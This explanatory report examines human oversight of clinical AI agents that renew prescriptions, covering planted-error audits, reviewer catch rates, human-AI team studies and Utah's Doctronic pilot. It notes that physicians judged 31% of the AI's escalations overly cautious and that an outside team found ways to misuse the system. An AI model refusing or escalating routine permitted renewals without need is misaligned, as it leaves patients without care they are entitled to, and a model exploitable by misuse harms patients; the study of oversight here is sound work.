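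Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted cases. Screeners judged 34% of the planted images unrealistic. This rose to 65% for images in which the software had put the threat among loose items in a tray, and fell to 8% for those with the threat in a bag. In a hospital, an invented patient with no history would look just as odd. A copy of a real record with one detail altered would be more convincing, but the hospital would have to protect the patient's privacy.

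Scoring an individual fairly takes many planted errors, and Buser recommends about 100 per screener. A clinician who reviews 100 cases a day, two of them with planted errors, would need 50 working days to reach 100. If the clinician has caught 14 of the first 20 errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. If the clinician has caught 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60–78%. Monthly figures are therefore more useful for a whole team than for one person.

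Reviewing planted orders adds little work, but one could do real harm if it reached a patient. Software must block it from reaching a pharmacy even if the reviewer approves it, and must keep it out of the patient's record and the agent's statistics. Staff should know in advance that the hospital plants errors and what it will do with the scores. If they fear punishment for every miss, they may reject anything doubtful.

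### Deciding before seeing the agent's answer

A reviewer who has already seen the agent's recommendation may look for reasons to agree with it. A hospital can try to prevent this by showing the reviewer only the patient's record at first, and revealing the agent's recommendation after the reviewer has made a decision. The experiments with wrong advice make it plausible that this would help, but they measured how much harm the advice did and didn't test the effect of delaying it.

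If deciding from scratch takes six minutes per case instead of three, 250 escalated cases take 25 hours instead of 12.5. Clinicians can also stick with their own first answer, as may have happened in the GPT-4 trial.

A hospital could limit this method to a random sample and to the most dangerous drugs. The random sample would also help the hospital estimate the agent's error rate, but a third person has to decide who was right when the clinician and the agent disagree.

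Haselager, van de Groes and van Hooff propose a lighter alternative, a "reflection machine" that prompts the clinician with questions instead of suggesting a decision. For an apixaban renewal, one question might be what in the chart could make the drug unsafe this month. The idea still needs a trial. The questions would also have to vary, because a reviewer who sees the same one 50 times a day will probably stop reading it.

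### A second reviewer

A second human reviewer, like a second AI grader, helps only by catching errors that the first misses. If neither reviewer can see the telephone notes, for example, both might miss a fall recorded there.

Becker and colleagues cite conflicting laboratory results on whether a second searcher makes people less likely to miss rare targets. In radiology, research cited by Vedadi and colleagues found that using multiple readers improves accuracy but considerably increases mental workload.

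A second review of all 250 escalated cases would double the work to 25 hours, so most hospitals would have to reserve it for decisions that could do serious or irreversible harm. The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict. Otherwise, a respected colleague's signature could bias them just as the agent's recommendation can, and each reviewer might be less careful because they assume the other is checking. Before paying for a second reviewer, a hospital could compare how well two reviewers do with how well a single reviewer does when given six minutes per case.

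### Caps, breaks and rotation

European rules let airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. Buser and colleagues tested this limit in a laboratory, where one group of screeners worked for an hour without a break and another took ten minutes off after every 20. Both groups maintained their performance, and the breaks made no difference to it, although the work may have become more stressful over time.

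In a four-month study at a European airport, screeners worked in sessions of up to 60 minutes. Their detection rate fell during a session only when they were inspecting many images per minute. Time on the task mainly changed how readily they rejected a bag, rather than how well they could tell a dangerous bag from a harmless one. Screeners also differed markedly from one another. Buser suggests making sessions more flexible and says airports could consider extending them to 30 or 40 minutes.

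For a hospital, this suggests limiting how fast reviewers work before limiting how long their sessions last. At three minutes per case, the limit would be 20 cases an hour. But reading a chart is slower and more varied than looking at a bag, so the hospital should check its own reviewers' catch rates at different speeds.

Forcing reviewers to wait before they can click "approve" is unlikely to be enough. Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed in laboratory studies to solve the problem of people missing rare targets, including a compulsory delay and a display of the areas the searcher had not yet looked at.

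Any cap also needs a rule for what happens when reviewers reach it. Sending out the remaining prescriptions unreviewed protects the clinicians but puts patients at risk. If the prescriptions wait until morning, someone may run out of apixaban. The hospital needs a reserve reviewer or a way to send urgent cases to the patient's own clinic.

Rotating clinicians between reviewing and ordinary prescribing makes the work less monotonous and maintains their prescribing skills. But if review shifts are too short or too far apart, clinicians don't learn to recognize the agent's usual mistakes. Unfinished cases can also be lost at each handover.

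### Showing uncertainty

Reviewers could use their time better if they knew which cases needed the most attention. Cues about how far to trust each recommendation helped physicians in the ChatGPT-5.1 trial. A hospital would need reliable cues every day, and the agent's own confidence scores would not be enough on their own.

Marking one case as doubtful also suggests that the others are safe. If reviewers stop opening the charts of cases marked "high confidence", they will miss the agent's errors in those cases. A hospital can check for this by planting some of its test errors in cases with that label.

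Specific warnings, such as "No kidney test since March", are probably safer than percentages, such as "87% confident", because they give the reviewer something to verify. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of software for prostate scans, describes a similar approach. The software sends uncertain inputs to manual review, and users who see a poor image or an inconsistent result pass the case to a radiologist and record why.

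The warnings should also be short. Vedadi and colleagues cite research in which efforts to make decision support easier to interpret increased clinicians' mental workload, partly because the text descriptions were long.

### Practice without the agent

Automation also eroded pilots' skill and awareness (Ong and Huemer, 2026). A hospital could respond to this risk by having clinicians handle some requests from the beginning, without the agent. Handling 20 of 1,000 daily requests this way would take two hours, at six minutes each.

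The colonoscopy studies give only mixed support for this. The Polish doctors' unaided detection fell even though they still did some examinations without AI, so regular practice may not be enough to preserve a skill. Feedback may matter too, since a clinician who renews 20 prescriptions and never learns what happened to the patients won't necessarily get better at the task.

Practice without the agent can also burden patients, who may wait longer for care and, if the agent is more accurate than the clinician, face a higher risk of error. Clinicians can do some of this practice on past cases, where no patient is waiting and the hospital already knows the outcome. But practising on past cases can't show whether the clinic still has enough staff, working logins and up-to-date procedures to run without the agent, so it can't fully replace live work.

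### Why a low override rate proves little

Hospitals usually have plenty of data on what reviewers do. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists edits, overrides, acceptance and rejection among the evidence from human review. Overrides are easy to count but hard to interpret. Suppose two hospitals each review 1,000 renewals and reject ten.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
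|---|---|---|
| Wrong renewals proposed by the agent | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong renewals that reviewers rejected | 9 | 10 |
| Sound renewals that reviewers rejected | 1 | 0 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong renewals that reached patients | 1 | 40 |

Both hospitals would report that clinicians agreed with the agent 99% of the time, but they can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting some. If the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, reviewers will catch about 90% of them in Hospital A and 20% in Hospital B. Each hospital can then divide its number of correct rejections by its catch rate to estimate how many errors the agent made. That gives 9/0.9, or 10, in Hospital A and 10/0.2, or 50, in Hospital B. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the estimate will be too low.

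A high rate of intervention is ambiguous too. Physicians overseeing AMIE edited its notes often and believed many of the edits were clinically important, but independent raters found no reliable improvement.

The catch rate also needs a partner, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Suppose one clinician catches 80% of planted errors and wrongly rejects 2% of sound renewals, while another catches 90% but wrongly rejects 15%. Psychologists separate the ability to tell good cases from bad ones from the general readiness to reject. A common measure of that ability is

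*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false rejection rate),

where *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The first clinician scores 2.9 and the second 2.3, so the first is better at telling the two apart despite the lower catch rate. Buser found that a variant of this measure suits X-ray images better, because the standard version assumes that dangerous and harmless images vary equally. Until someone has tested which version suits prescriptions, a hospital should report the two percentages separately. It can find the false rejections by having a second clinician re-examine a sample of rejected renewals.

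Shorter review times and fewer opened charts can give an earlier warning, but experienced reviewers may be fast because they know where to look, so a hospital should investigate when the catch rate also falls. If it drops from 70% to 40% over six months, the hospital should first check the pace of review and whether a few reviewers account for most of the decline. In the earlier example, where a review cost $10 and a fresh decision by a clinician cost $50 including expected harm, review stops being the better choice once the catch rate falls below a third.

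## Does a human reviewer always make care safer?

Reviewers who catch an agent's errors also reverse some of its correct decisions. If the agent is rarely wrong, they can reverse more correct decisions than incorrect ones.

### When review adds errors

Suppose an agent makes the wrong decision in 2% of cases. A clinician reviews every decision, catches 40% of the errors and wrongly reverses 1% of the correct decisions. The table shows what happens in 10,000 cases.

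| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors that reach patients | 200 | 120 |
| Correct decisions that the reviewer turns into errors | 0 | 98 |
| Total errors | 200 (2.00%) | 218 (2.18%) |

The reviewer fixes 80 errors and creates 98. If *e* is the agent's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly reverses, review reduces the number of errors only when

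*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

In this example, the reviewer would have to catch more than 49% of the agent's errors (0.98/2) to fix more errors than they create. Cutting wrong reversals from 1% to 0.8% would also be enough, since the reviewer would then create 78 errors and fix 80.

The same reviewer does more harm as the agent improves. With these two rates, review helps only if the agent is wrong in more than about 2.4% of cases. If the agent is wrong in 0.2% of cases, the reviewer fixes 8 errors and creates about 100. However, reviewers might overrule a better agent less often.

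Counting errors treats them all as equally harmful. Let *H* be the harm that catching an error prevents, *h* the harm that a wrong reversal causes and *D* the average harm per case from waiting for the review. Review then helps when

*ecH* > (1 − *e*)*fh* + *D*.

If a wrong reversal means only a phone call and a day's wait, an agent's error might do ten times as much harm. Review would then prevent 800 units of harm and cause 98, so it would be worthwhile unless waiting harmed the average patient by more than 0.07 units. With apixaban the two harms may be closer in size, because a patient who is wrongly refused the drug may have a stroke.

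It also matters which errors the reviewer catches. Suppose 20 of the agent's 200 errors are life-threatening. One reviewer catches all 20 plus 60 minor errors, while another catches 80 minor errors and none of the life-threatening ones. Both catch 40% of the errors, but only the first is likely to make patients safer.

Waiting for a clinician can slow treatment that needs frequent adjustment. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a 2023 trial in which people with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI. They reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. No group in the trial had a clinician approve the AI's doses, so the trial can't show how much of the delay came from approval.

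### AI alone, clinicians alone and both together

On average, AI improves people's work more reliably than people improve the AI's. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments with generative AI from 420 papers in medicine and many other fields. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. But in the comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by about a third of a standard deviation. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, and results varied so much that the average is a poor predictor for any one clinic.

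Whether a human reviewer makes care safer depends largely on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the same team's 2024 analysis of 106 experiments. Human-AI pairs outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In clinical research, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 52 studies and similarly found that pairs rarely achieved the full benefit of combining their strengths.

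*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives the first condition above for cases where the AI is more accurate than the clinician and the clinician never changes an answer that the AI agrees with. In those cases, the pair is more accurate than either alone only if the clinician's correct overrides of the AI outnumber the wrong ones. The paper also gathers data from seven studies in which clinicians answered, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The counts from those studies give these rates.

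| Task | AI alone | Clinicians alone | AI errors corrected | Correct AI answers reversed | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI | 80% | 76% | 203 of 306 (66%) | 249 of 1,242 (20%) | 77% |
| Heart tracings | 70% | 59% | 72 of 252 (29%) | 102 of 588 (17%) | 66% |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 78% | 79% | 55 of 64 (86%) | 25 of 224 (11%) | 88% |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 83% | 73% | 414 of 852 (49%) | 702 of 4,297 (16%) | 78% |
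| Small-bowel inflammation | 81% | 78% | 339 of 860 (39%) | 360 of 3,620 (10%) | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 80% | 83% | 546 of 869 (63%) | 360 of 3,467 (10%) | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions | 73% | 77% | 1,199 of 2,865 (42%) | 424 of 7,715 (5%) | 80% |

Clinicians lowered the AI's accuracy in the four tasks where it was better than they were, and raised it in the other three. Campagner and colleagues suspect a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but stubbornness seems to have done more damage. The radiologists corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors on knee scans but overruled a fifth of its correct answers. Across the seven studies, in nearly nine in ten cases where clinicians wrongly overruled the AI, they were keeping their own mistaken first answer. Reviewers who decide before seeing an agent's recommendation could also stick with their mistakes.

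The AI systems in these studies were wrong in about 17% to 30% of cases, and five of the seven were simulated. If an agent were wrong in only 2% of 10,000 cases, a reviewer who reversed 5% of its correct decisions would create 490 errors and could fix at most 200.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines how radiologists in ordinary practice used software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have been checking less. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the software had not flagged, both the radiologist and the software found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans done within 30 days. Either the first diagnosis was wrong or treatment had dissolved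 the clot, so the follow-up scans don't show who was right.

Trials with language models have also produced mixed results. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 designed to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians scored 75% with ordinary references, 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they saw it after giving their own. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of physicians who used it. In a sample of cases where the AI saw the physician's three diagnoses first, its list included all three 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. A hospital that wants independent opinions from the physician and the AI should therefore have each give a diagnosis before seeing the other's.

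Physicians overseeing Google's g-AMIE worsened its diagnoses more often than they improved them, but other studies found that physicians and AI together did better than either alone. ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses* describes research on more than 2,100 cases, in which physicians and language models tended to make different mistakes. The researchers combined diagnoses made separately, so no physician could overrule a correct AI diagnosis. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* tested something closer to review, with physicians revising AI drafts about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Healthcare professionals rated the texts, and an estimated 85% of ratings were 4 or higher for the revised drafts, compared with 65% for the physicians' own texts and 53% for unrevised drafts. A physician may find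 it easier to improve a letter than to spot a rare prescribing error.

### MIRA

MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) has to gather information itself, as a doctor in an emergency department would. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues tested it on 574 emergency cases they had rebuilt from real hospital records, in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Nature, June 2026). MIRA questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests, made a diagnosis and planned treatment and admission. It could choose from more than 85,000 actions, according to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026). Physicians worked through 311 of the cases with the same tools, and MIRA's diagnoses were more accurate than theirs.

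Newer models do better still. In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), an updated version of MIRA using Claude Sonnet 5 correctly diagnosed 92.8% of the benchmark's 437 admissions.

But a stored record does not change in response to what the agent does, so no patient could deteriorate while waiting for a scan. If MIRA ordered a test that the real patient had never had, the system returned only "N/A", as a referee noted in the peer review file for *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Every case had one of eight diagnoses, and the researchers had removed ambiguous cases. All the patients had needed admission, so the test could not show whether MIRA would admit people who should have gone home.

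The referees also found problems with the first draft's comparison between MIRA and physicians. MIRA matched 94.6% of the patients' regular medicines and the physicians matched only 5.1%, but the scoring gave physicians no credit for writing "continue home meds" instead of listing every drug. Four of the six physicians were residents. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* describes a stronger published comparison, in which four board-certified physicians each worked up a separate share of the 311 cases.

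The study compared MIRA with physicians, not with physicians reviewing MIRA's work, so it didn't measure how often a reviewer would catch errors or wrongly reverse correct diagnoses. If the reviewer in the first example checked 10,000 diagnoses by an agent with 92.8% accuracy, the reviewer would fix 288 of its 720 errors and create 93 new ones, a net reduction of 195. But if the reviewer wrongly reversed 5% of the correct diagnoses, review would create 464 errors, more than it fixed. MIRA's success against physicians is therefore not enough to decide whether a physician should review its work. Jakob Kather, who led the team, compares such agents to an aircraft's autopilot and says that physicians will always keep ultimate responsibility.

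### Should a clinician approve every case?

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues make the strongest case against requiring human approval in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 viewpoint in JAMA. They argue that when AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, people who step in to correct it will probably make the result worse. Medical Economics reports that they attribute this to physicians' distrust of algorithms and loss of skill. They also point to chess, where computers alone had surpassed the best human-computer teams by 2017.

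The arithmetic supports them when the agent's error rate is very low, and so do the four tasks in which clinicians overruled a more accurate AI. But they need evidence that AI is better with the patients a hospital actually treats, and they acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated examinations. In one study they cite, Microsoft's diagnostic system did about four times as well as physicians who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Their comparison with chess is also imperfect, because a chess computer has the whole board while a clinical agent may not have the telephone note about last night's fall. Two of the four proponents also have a financial interest in AI care. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

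*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026), an earlier JAMA viewpoint, makes a less sweeping argument. It would let regulators license agents to make decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. As Bergman described the process to Penn LDI, a health policy institute, an AI system would have to match the median human candidate on the US medical licensing examinations, then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. It would then receive a temporary licence for a defined scope, which might still exclude prescribing without a clinician.

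Bergman's example is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. Patients there may wait weeks for a human decision, so the harm from delay (*D*) could outweigh the errors that a reviewer would catch. That argument is weaker in a hospital where a pharmacist can check a prescription within minutes. The examinations would measure only the agent's accuracy on test questions, but the supervised period could be used to measure both of the reviewer's rates if independent clinicians judged every disagreement. Someone can support a licence without believing that reviewers do harm. Wachter expects physicians aided by AI to provide the best care and AI alone to be medicine's "economy class".

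The American Medical Association insists that physicians stay in the loop. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, quotes its chief executive, John Whyte, who doubts that patients with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) tested nine agents and four physicians on real chest-pain cases. The best agent had a dangerous-miss rate of 22.4%. Two physicians had rates of about 26%, and another had a rate of 50%. On the cases one of the better physicians handled, the agent's rate was 43.5% and the physician's was 26.1%.

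When an agent makes so many errors, a good physician could wrongly reverse quite a few of its decisions and still make patients safer. Whyte's position is harder to defend for routine refills if the agent is rarely wrong and reviewers are careless. The Association also values human connection and clinical judgement, which error counts don't measure. But physicians can remain central without signing every refill, for example by choosing the drug list, talking to patients and treating the cases that an agent escalates.

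A third approach keeps people in charge of the safety parameters and audits but doesn't require them to approve each case. Mesko (2026), in *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, would widen an agent's autonomy as evidence accumulates and require it to refer uncertain cases to clinicians. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, proposes a similar division for scans, with AI reading the cases where its confidence is high and clinicians reading the rest. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, his team found that AI help did not improve the average accuracy of 227 radiologists, even though the AI alone outperformed most of them. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI divided the work, but they caution that the division may not have been the cause.

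In the example with 10,000 cases, suppose the safety parameters escalate 2,000 cases that contain 140 of the 200 errors. The error rate among the escalated cases is 7%, well above the break-even point of 2.4%. With the same two rates as before, the reviewer fixes 56 errors and creates 19, so the total falls to 163. The overall error rate is then 1.63%, lower than with reviewing everything (2.18%) or nothing (2.00%).

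If the escalation rules picked cases no better than chance, the 2,000 would contain only 40 errors and the total would be 204. The third approach therefore works only if the rules find the risky cases. Even with good rules, 60 errors would go unreviewed, so irreversible treatments would still need case-by-case approval.

Better decisions also don't guarantee better health, as the physician Sumant Ranji argues in reply to the August viewpoint. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a Kenyan trial of 9,691 patients, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. AI help improved clinicians' decisions and records, but treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had it and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. ReachMD reports that this difference was not statistically significant. The trial had no group treated by AI alone, so it doesn't show whether the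 clinicians made the AI safer.

Ranji wants comparisons in real care that measure patients' outcomes and unintended harm. A trial would need about 100,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 2.00% and 2.18%. A hospital could measure how often its reviewers catch errors and how often they reverse correct decisions, which would show sooner whether the reviewers help.

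## What has Utah's prescribing pilot shown so far?

The published figures from Utah's pilot show how often Doctronic's own physicians agreed with its AI while a physician still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They don't show how often reviewers catch a prescribing agent's errors or reverse its correct decisions, though the pilot could measure both.

### The October 2025 agreement

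State officials and Doctronic signed the agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025. The state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026, although KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* reported that it had gone live in December. The twelve-month term began at signing, so more than a month of it had passed before any patient could use the service.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic commits the state's licensing division not to act against the company for practising without a licence, or against a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals. The agreement does not license the AI, and its protection does not cover Doctronic's other services and lasts only while the company keeps to the terms.

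The AI may renew a prescription that a licensed provider has written for any of 192 listed drugs. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The 192 drugs include vitamin E and melatonin, but also antidepressants, contraceptives, prednisone and apixaban.

After the identity check, the patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name. If it can't do both, the patient gets an email address for technical support. After a successful match, a Utah-licensed provider takes over the case if the Surescripts pharmacy record shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.

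Otherwise the AI asks why the patient takes the drug and how well it works. It also asks about side effects, symptoms, allergies, other medicines and recent illness, and whether the patient has had the blood tests the drug requires. The woman who fell and hit her head could mention the fall here, but only if she thought of it as a medical event.

The AI must escalate a case that is too complex, contains conflicting information or suggests that the drug is causing harm. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

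Some of these safety parameters have no stated value. The AI escalates when complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", but the agreement does not list them. The agreement also limits how many refills a patient can have before seeing a clinician, but does not give the number.

### Three phases and no pass mark

Human review becomes lighter in each phase.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | What Doctronic measures |
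|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | AI approval rate, agreement with physicians, technical success |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone out | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

In phase three, Doctronic must also analyse escalated cases every quarter and review the whole system once a year.

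The agreement calls these measures benchmarks but sets no pass mark for any of them, so the decision to begin phase two depends on the Office's judgement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that a clinical tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric agreement rate before it moves to lighter monitoring, but Doctronic's agreement does not include one.

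Even a first phase with no serious errors would be weak evidence that such errors are rare. By the 3/*n* rule, if none occurred in 250 patients, the upper bound on the true rate would still be about 1.2%, or 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. If the next 1,000 patients also had none, the bound would fall to 0.24%, provided the reviewers had recognised every error and nobody had changed the system.

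These bounds also apply to all the drugs combined, not to each one. If one patient in 50 takes apixaban, the first 250 patients include only five who take it, and five renewals without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 45%. Under the signed agreement, correct renewals of vitamins and allergy drugs could have helped to release apixaban from prior approval.

The Office has since changed this rule so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. The Office must still approve each move. This change explains why accounts of the pilot often differ. For example, Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes physician review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, whereas the signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients.

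The new rule is safer but slower. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, physicians must check at least 2,250 prescriptions before all nine can advance. The AI had completed fewer than 600 requests by September, so at most two groups could have reached 250 by then. Aspirin and apixaban are also in the same class, so many aspirin renewals could still let apixaban advance on little evidence of its own.

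Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample in that phase, but the agreement requires physicians to review every renewal. The Office's published list of contract changes does not include a reduction to 10%. If physicians checked only 100 of the 1,000 patients and found no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious-error rate for that phase would be about 3% instead of 0.3%.

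Doctronic can update its system during the pilot. Its proposal, which is part of the agreement, describes regularly changing clinical guidelines and safety parameters and using clinical outcomes to train the AI. The agreement doesn't require a changed system to return to phase one, so the company could release a different version from the one physicians approved.

### What the first five months showed

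In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it.

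For every 1,000 cases, these percentages give roughly the following numbers.

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but the second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Neither physician found renewal appropriate | 22 |
| AI did not recommend renewal | 280 |

The 22 cases are not necessarily errors, since a physician may ask for more information about a patient who turns out to be fine. The 97% agreement rate also does not show that the AI was right. Second physicians reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so their reviews could only raise the rate, and if a first physician wrongly approved a renewal, nobody in this process reviewed it again.

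The first physicians also worked for Doctronic and saw the AI's recommendation. Experiments with wrong advice suggest that seeing it would make them more likely to agree. They judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so a physician who relied on it might approve a renewal without knowing about a worsening kidney test that the AI had missed. Nobody planted known errors in the cases, so we don't know what share of errors the physicians would catch.

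The sample was also small, and it may not represent everyone who asked for a renewal. The AI did not complete most requests, so the 72% probably leaves out many people who gave up or failed an earlier check.

Utah officials told the medical board in a presentation, *Healthcare AI*, that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That would be encouraging, but the presentation gives no figures. The five-month data cannot show how often physicians normally agree with each other, because second physicians saw only disputed cases, siding with the AI in about two-thirds of them. Measuring that rate would require two physicians to judge the same random sample without seeing each other's answers.

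The AI also appears to be cautious. Physicians agreed with 69% of its decisions to escalate a case for clinical reasons and considered the other 31% overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-chief executive, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might spare some patients a wait, but Doctronic gains from approving more, and its own physicians decided which escalations were unnecessary. An outside clinician should check a sample of those cases before the company loosens any rule. Once a rule is loosened, the earlier approvals would be weaker evidence about the new system.

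About three months into the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. When its physicians disagreed with the AI, Doctronic rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". An outside team that tried to misuse the system found vulnerabilities. The Office concluded that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely and that hard limits prevented the AI from prescribing controlled substances.

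A physician approved every renewal during this period, so the absence of reported harm is weak evidence that the AI is safe on its own.

The pilot has produced even less evidence of benefit. The Department had only anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories, and it had postponed most measurements of benefit until later phases. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients soon returned to renew a second or third drug. That suggests they found the service convenient, but not that they took their medicines more reliably or became healthier. The agreement doesn't require Doctronic to compare its patients with people who renew through a clinic.

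### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended in a letter that the state suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that reassessment, a patient could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

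The board members also objected that they learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its benchmark results with the state medical board, so it evidently expected the board to have some part in judging the pilot.

State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it proved unsafe. They invited the board to examine the data but complained that its members had agreed on the letter outside a public meeting.

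The officials had a good answer to the immediate safety concern. In April, physicians still had to approve renewals beforehand, so suspending the pilot would have protected patients only from renewals that a physician had also judged acceptable. That answer no longer applies once phase two begins. The board's main argument is about renewals that nobody reassesses beforehand, and the safeguard used in phase one is not evidence that those would be safe.

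The board's argument also has a weakness. Its letter describes how clinicians should handle refills, but the Office's research found that covering clinicians often approve them with little review. If ordinary clinics miss the same problems, stopping the AI would not make patients safer. Settling this would require comparing errors in renewals by the AI and by clinicians, using complete patient records.

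The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, shared the board's concern. In June, it urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Pavelle responded to the call for suspension by saying that Doctronic was taking part in the process as designed, according to News From The States. The Office and the board later set up a joint working group, and the Office asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

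### Health records and riskier drugs

In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) also considered three options for giving the AI more information.

| Option | What happens if Doctronic has no health record from another provider |
|---|---|
| A: requirement | No renewal unless the patient agrees to a free video or telephone appointment |
| B: encouragement | The AI recommends sharing the record or booking the appointment; if the patient refuses, it asks why and can still renew |
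| C: no change | The AI renews under the existing rules |

Under options A and B, this step would come on the patient's first or second visit to the site.

The Office recommended Option B. It worried that Option A would exclude patients who have no regular doctor, who don't want an appointment, or whose doctor's records Doctronic cannot retrieve. It cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The excluded patients might also benefit most from an easier way to renew a prescription. Option B would at least show why patients refuse, which could help the state remove practical obstacles.

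The Office's safety argument for B is less convincing. The Office reasoned that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a full record matters most. But the same memorandum explains that kidney tests are relevant to metformin and liver tests to statins, and both are on the list. It also proposes that Doctronic have current laboratory results on file before releasing apixaban. The Office's other reason was that physicians reviewed every renewal in phase one, but that protection ends in the next phase. A patient who declined to share a record would then have neither the full record nor the guaranteed physician review as a safeguard.

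The memorandum's rules for particular drugs are more precise than those in the original agreement. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which all increase the risk of bleeding, the first renewal would last only 30 days. A physician would see the patient at about day 90 to check kidney function and whether the drug was still necessary, then review the treatment twice a year. Patients taking prednisone long term would see a physician at day 60 and every quarter afterwards. The AI could not renew short, tapering courses of steroids, because each course needs its own prescription.

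It is unclear how many of these proposals are in force. The Office's list of contract changes includes removing flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate used in some headache tablets. The state's presentation to the board mentions better requirements for health records and clearer procedures for certain drugs, but gives no details.

According to the presentation, an independent evaluation has also begun, and outsiders will validate Doctronic's data. Validation could catch counting errors, but not errors that both the AI and its reviewers missed. The evaluators would learn more by judging a random sample of approved renewals against the patients' full records, without seeing the AI's recommendations.

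### Legion Health's psychiatric renewals

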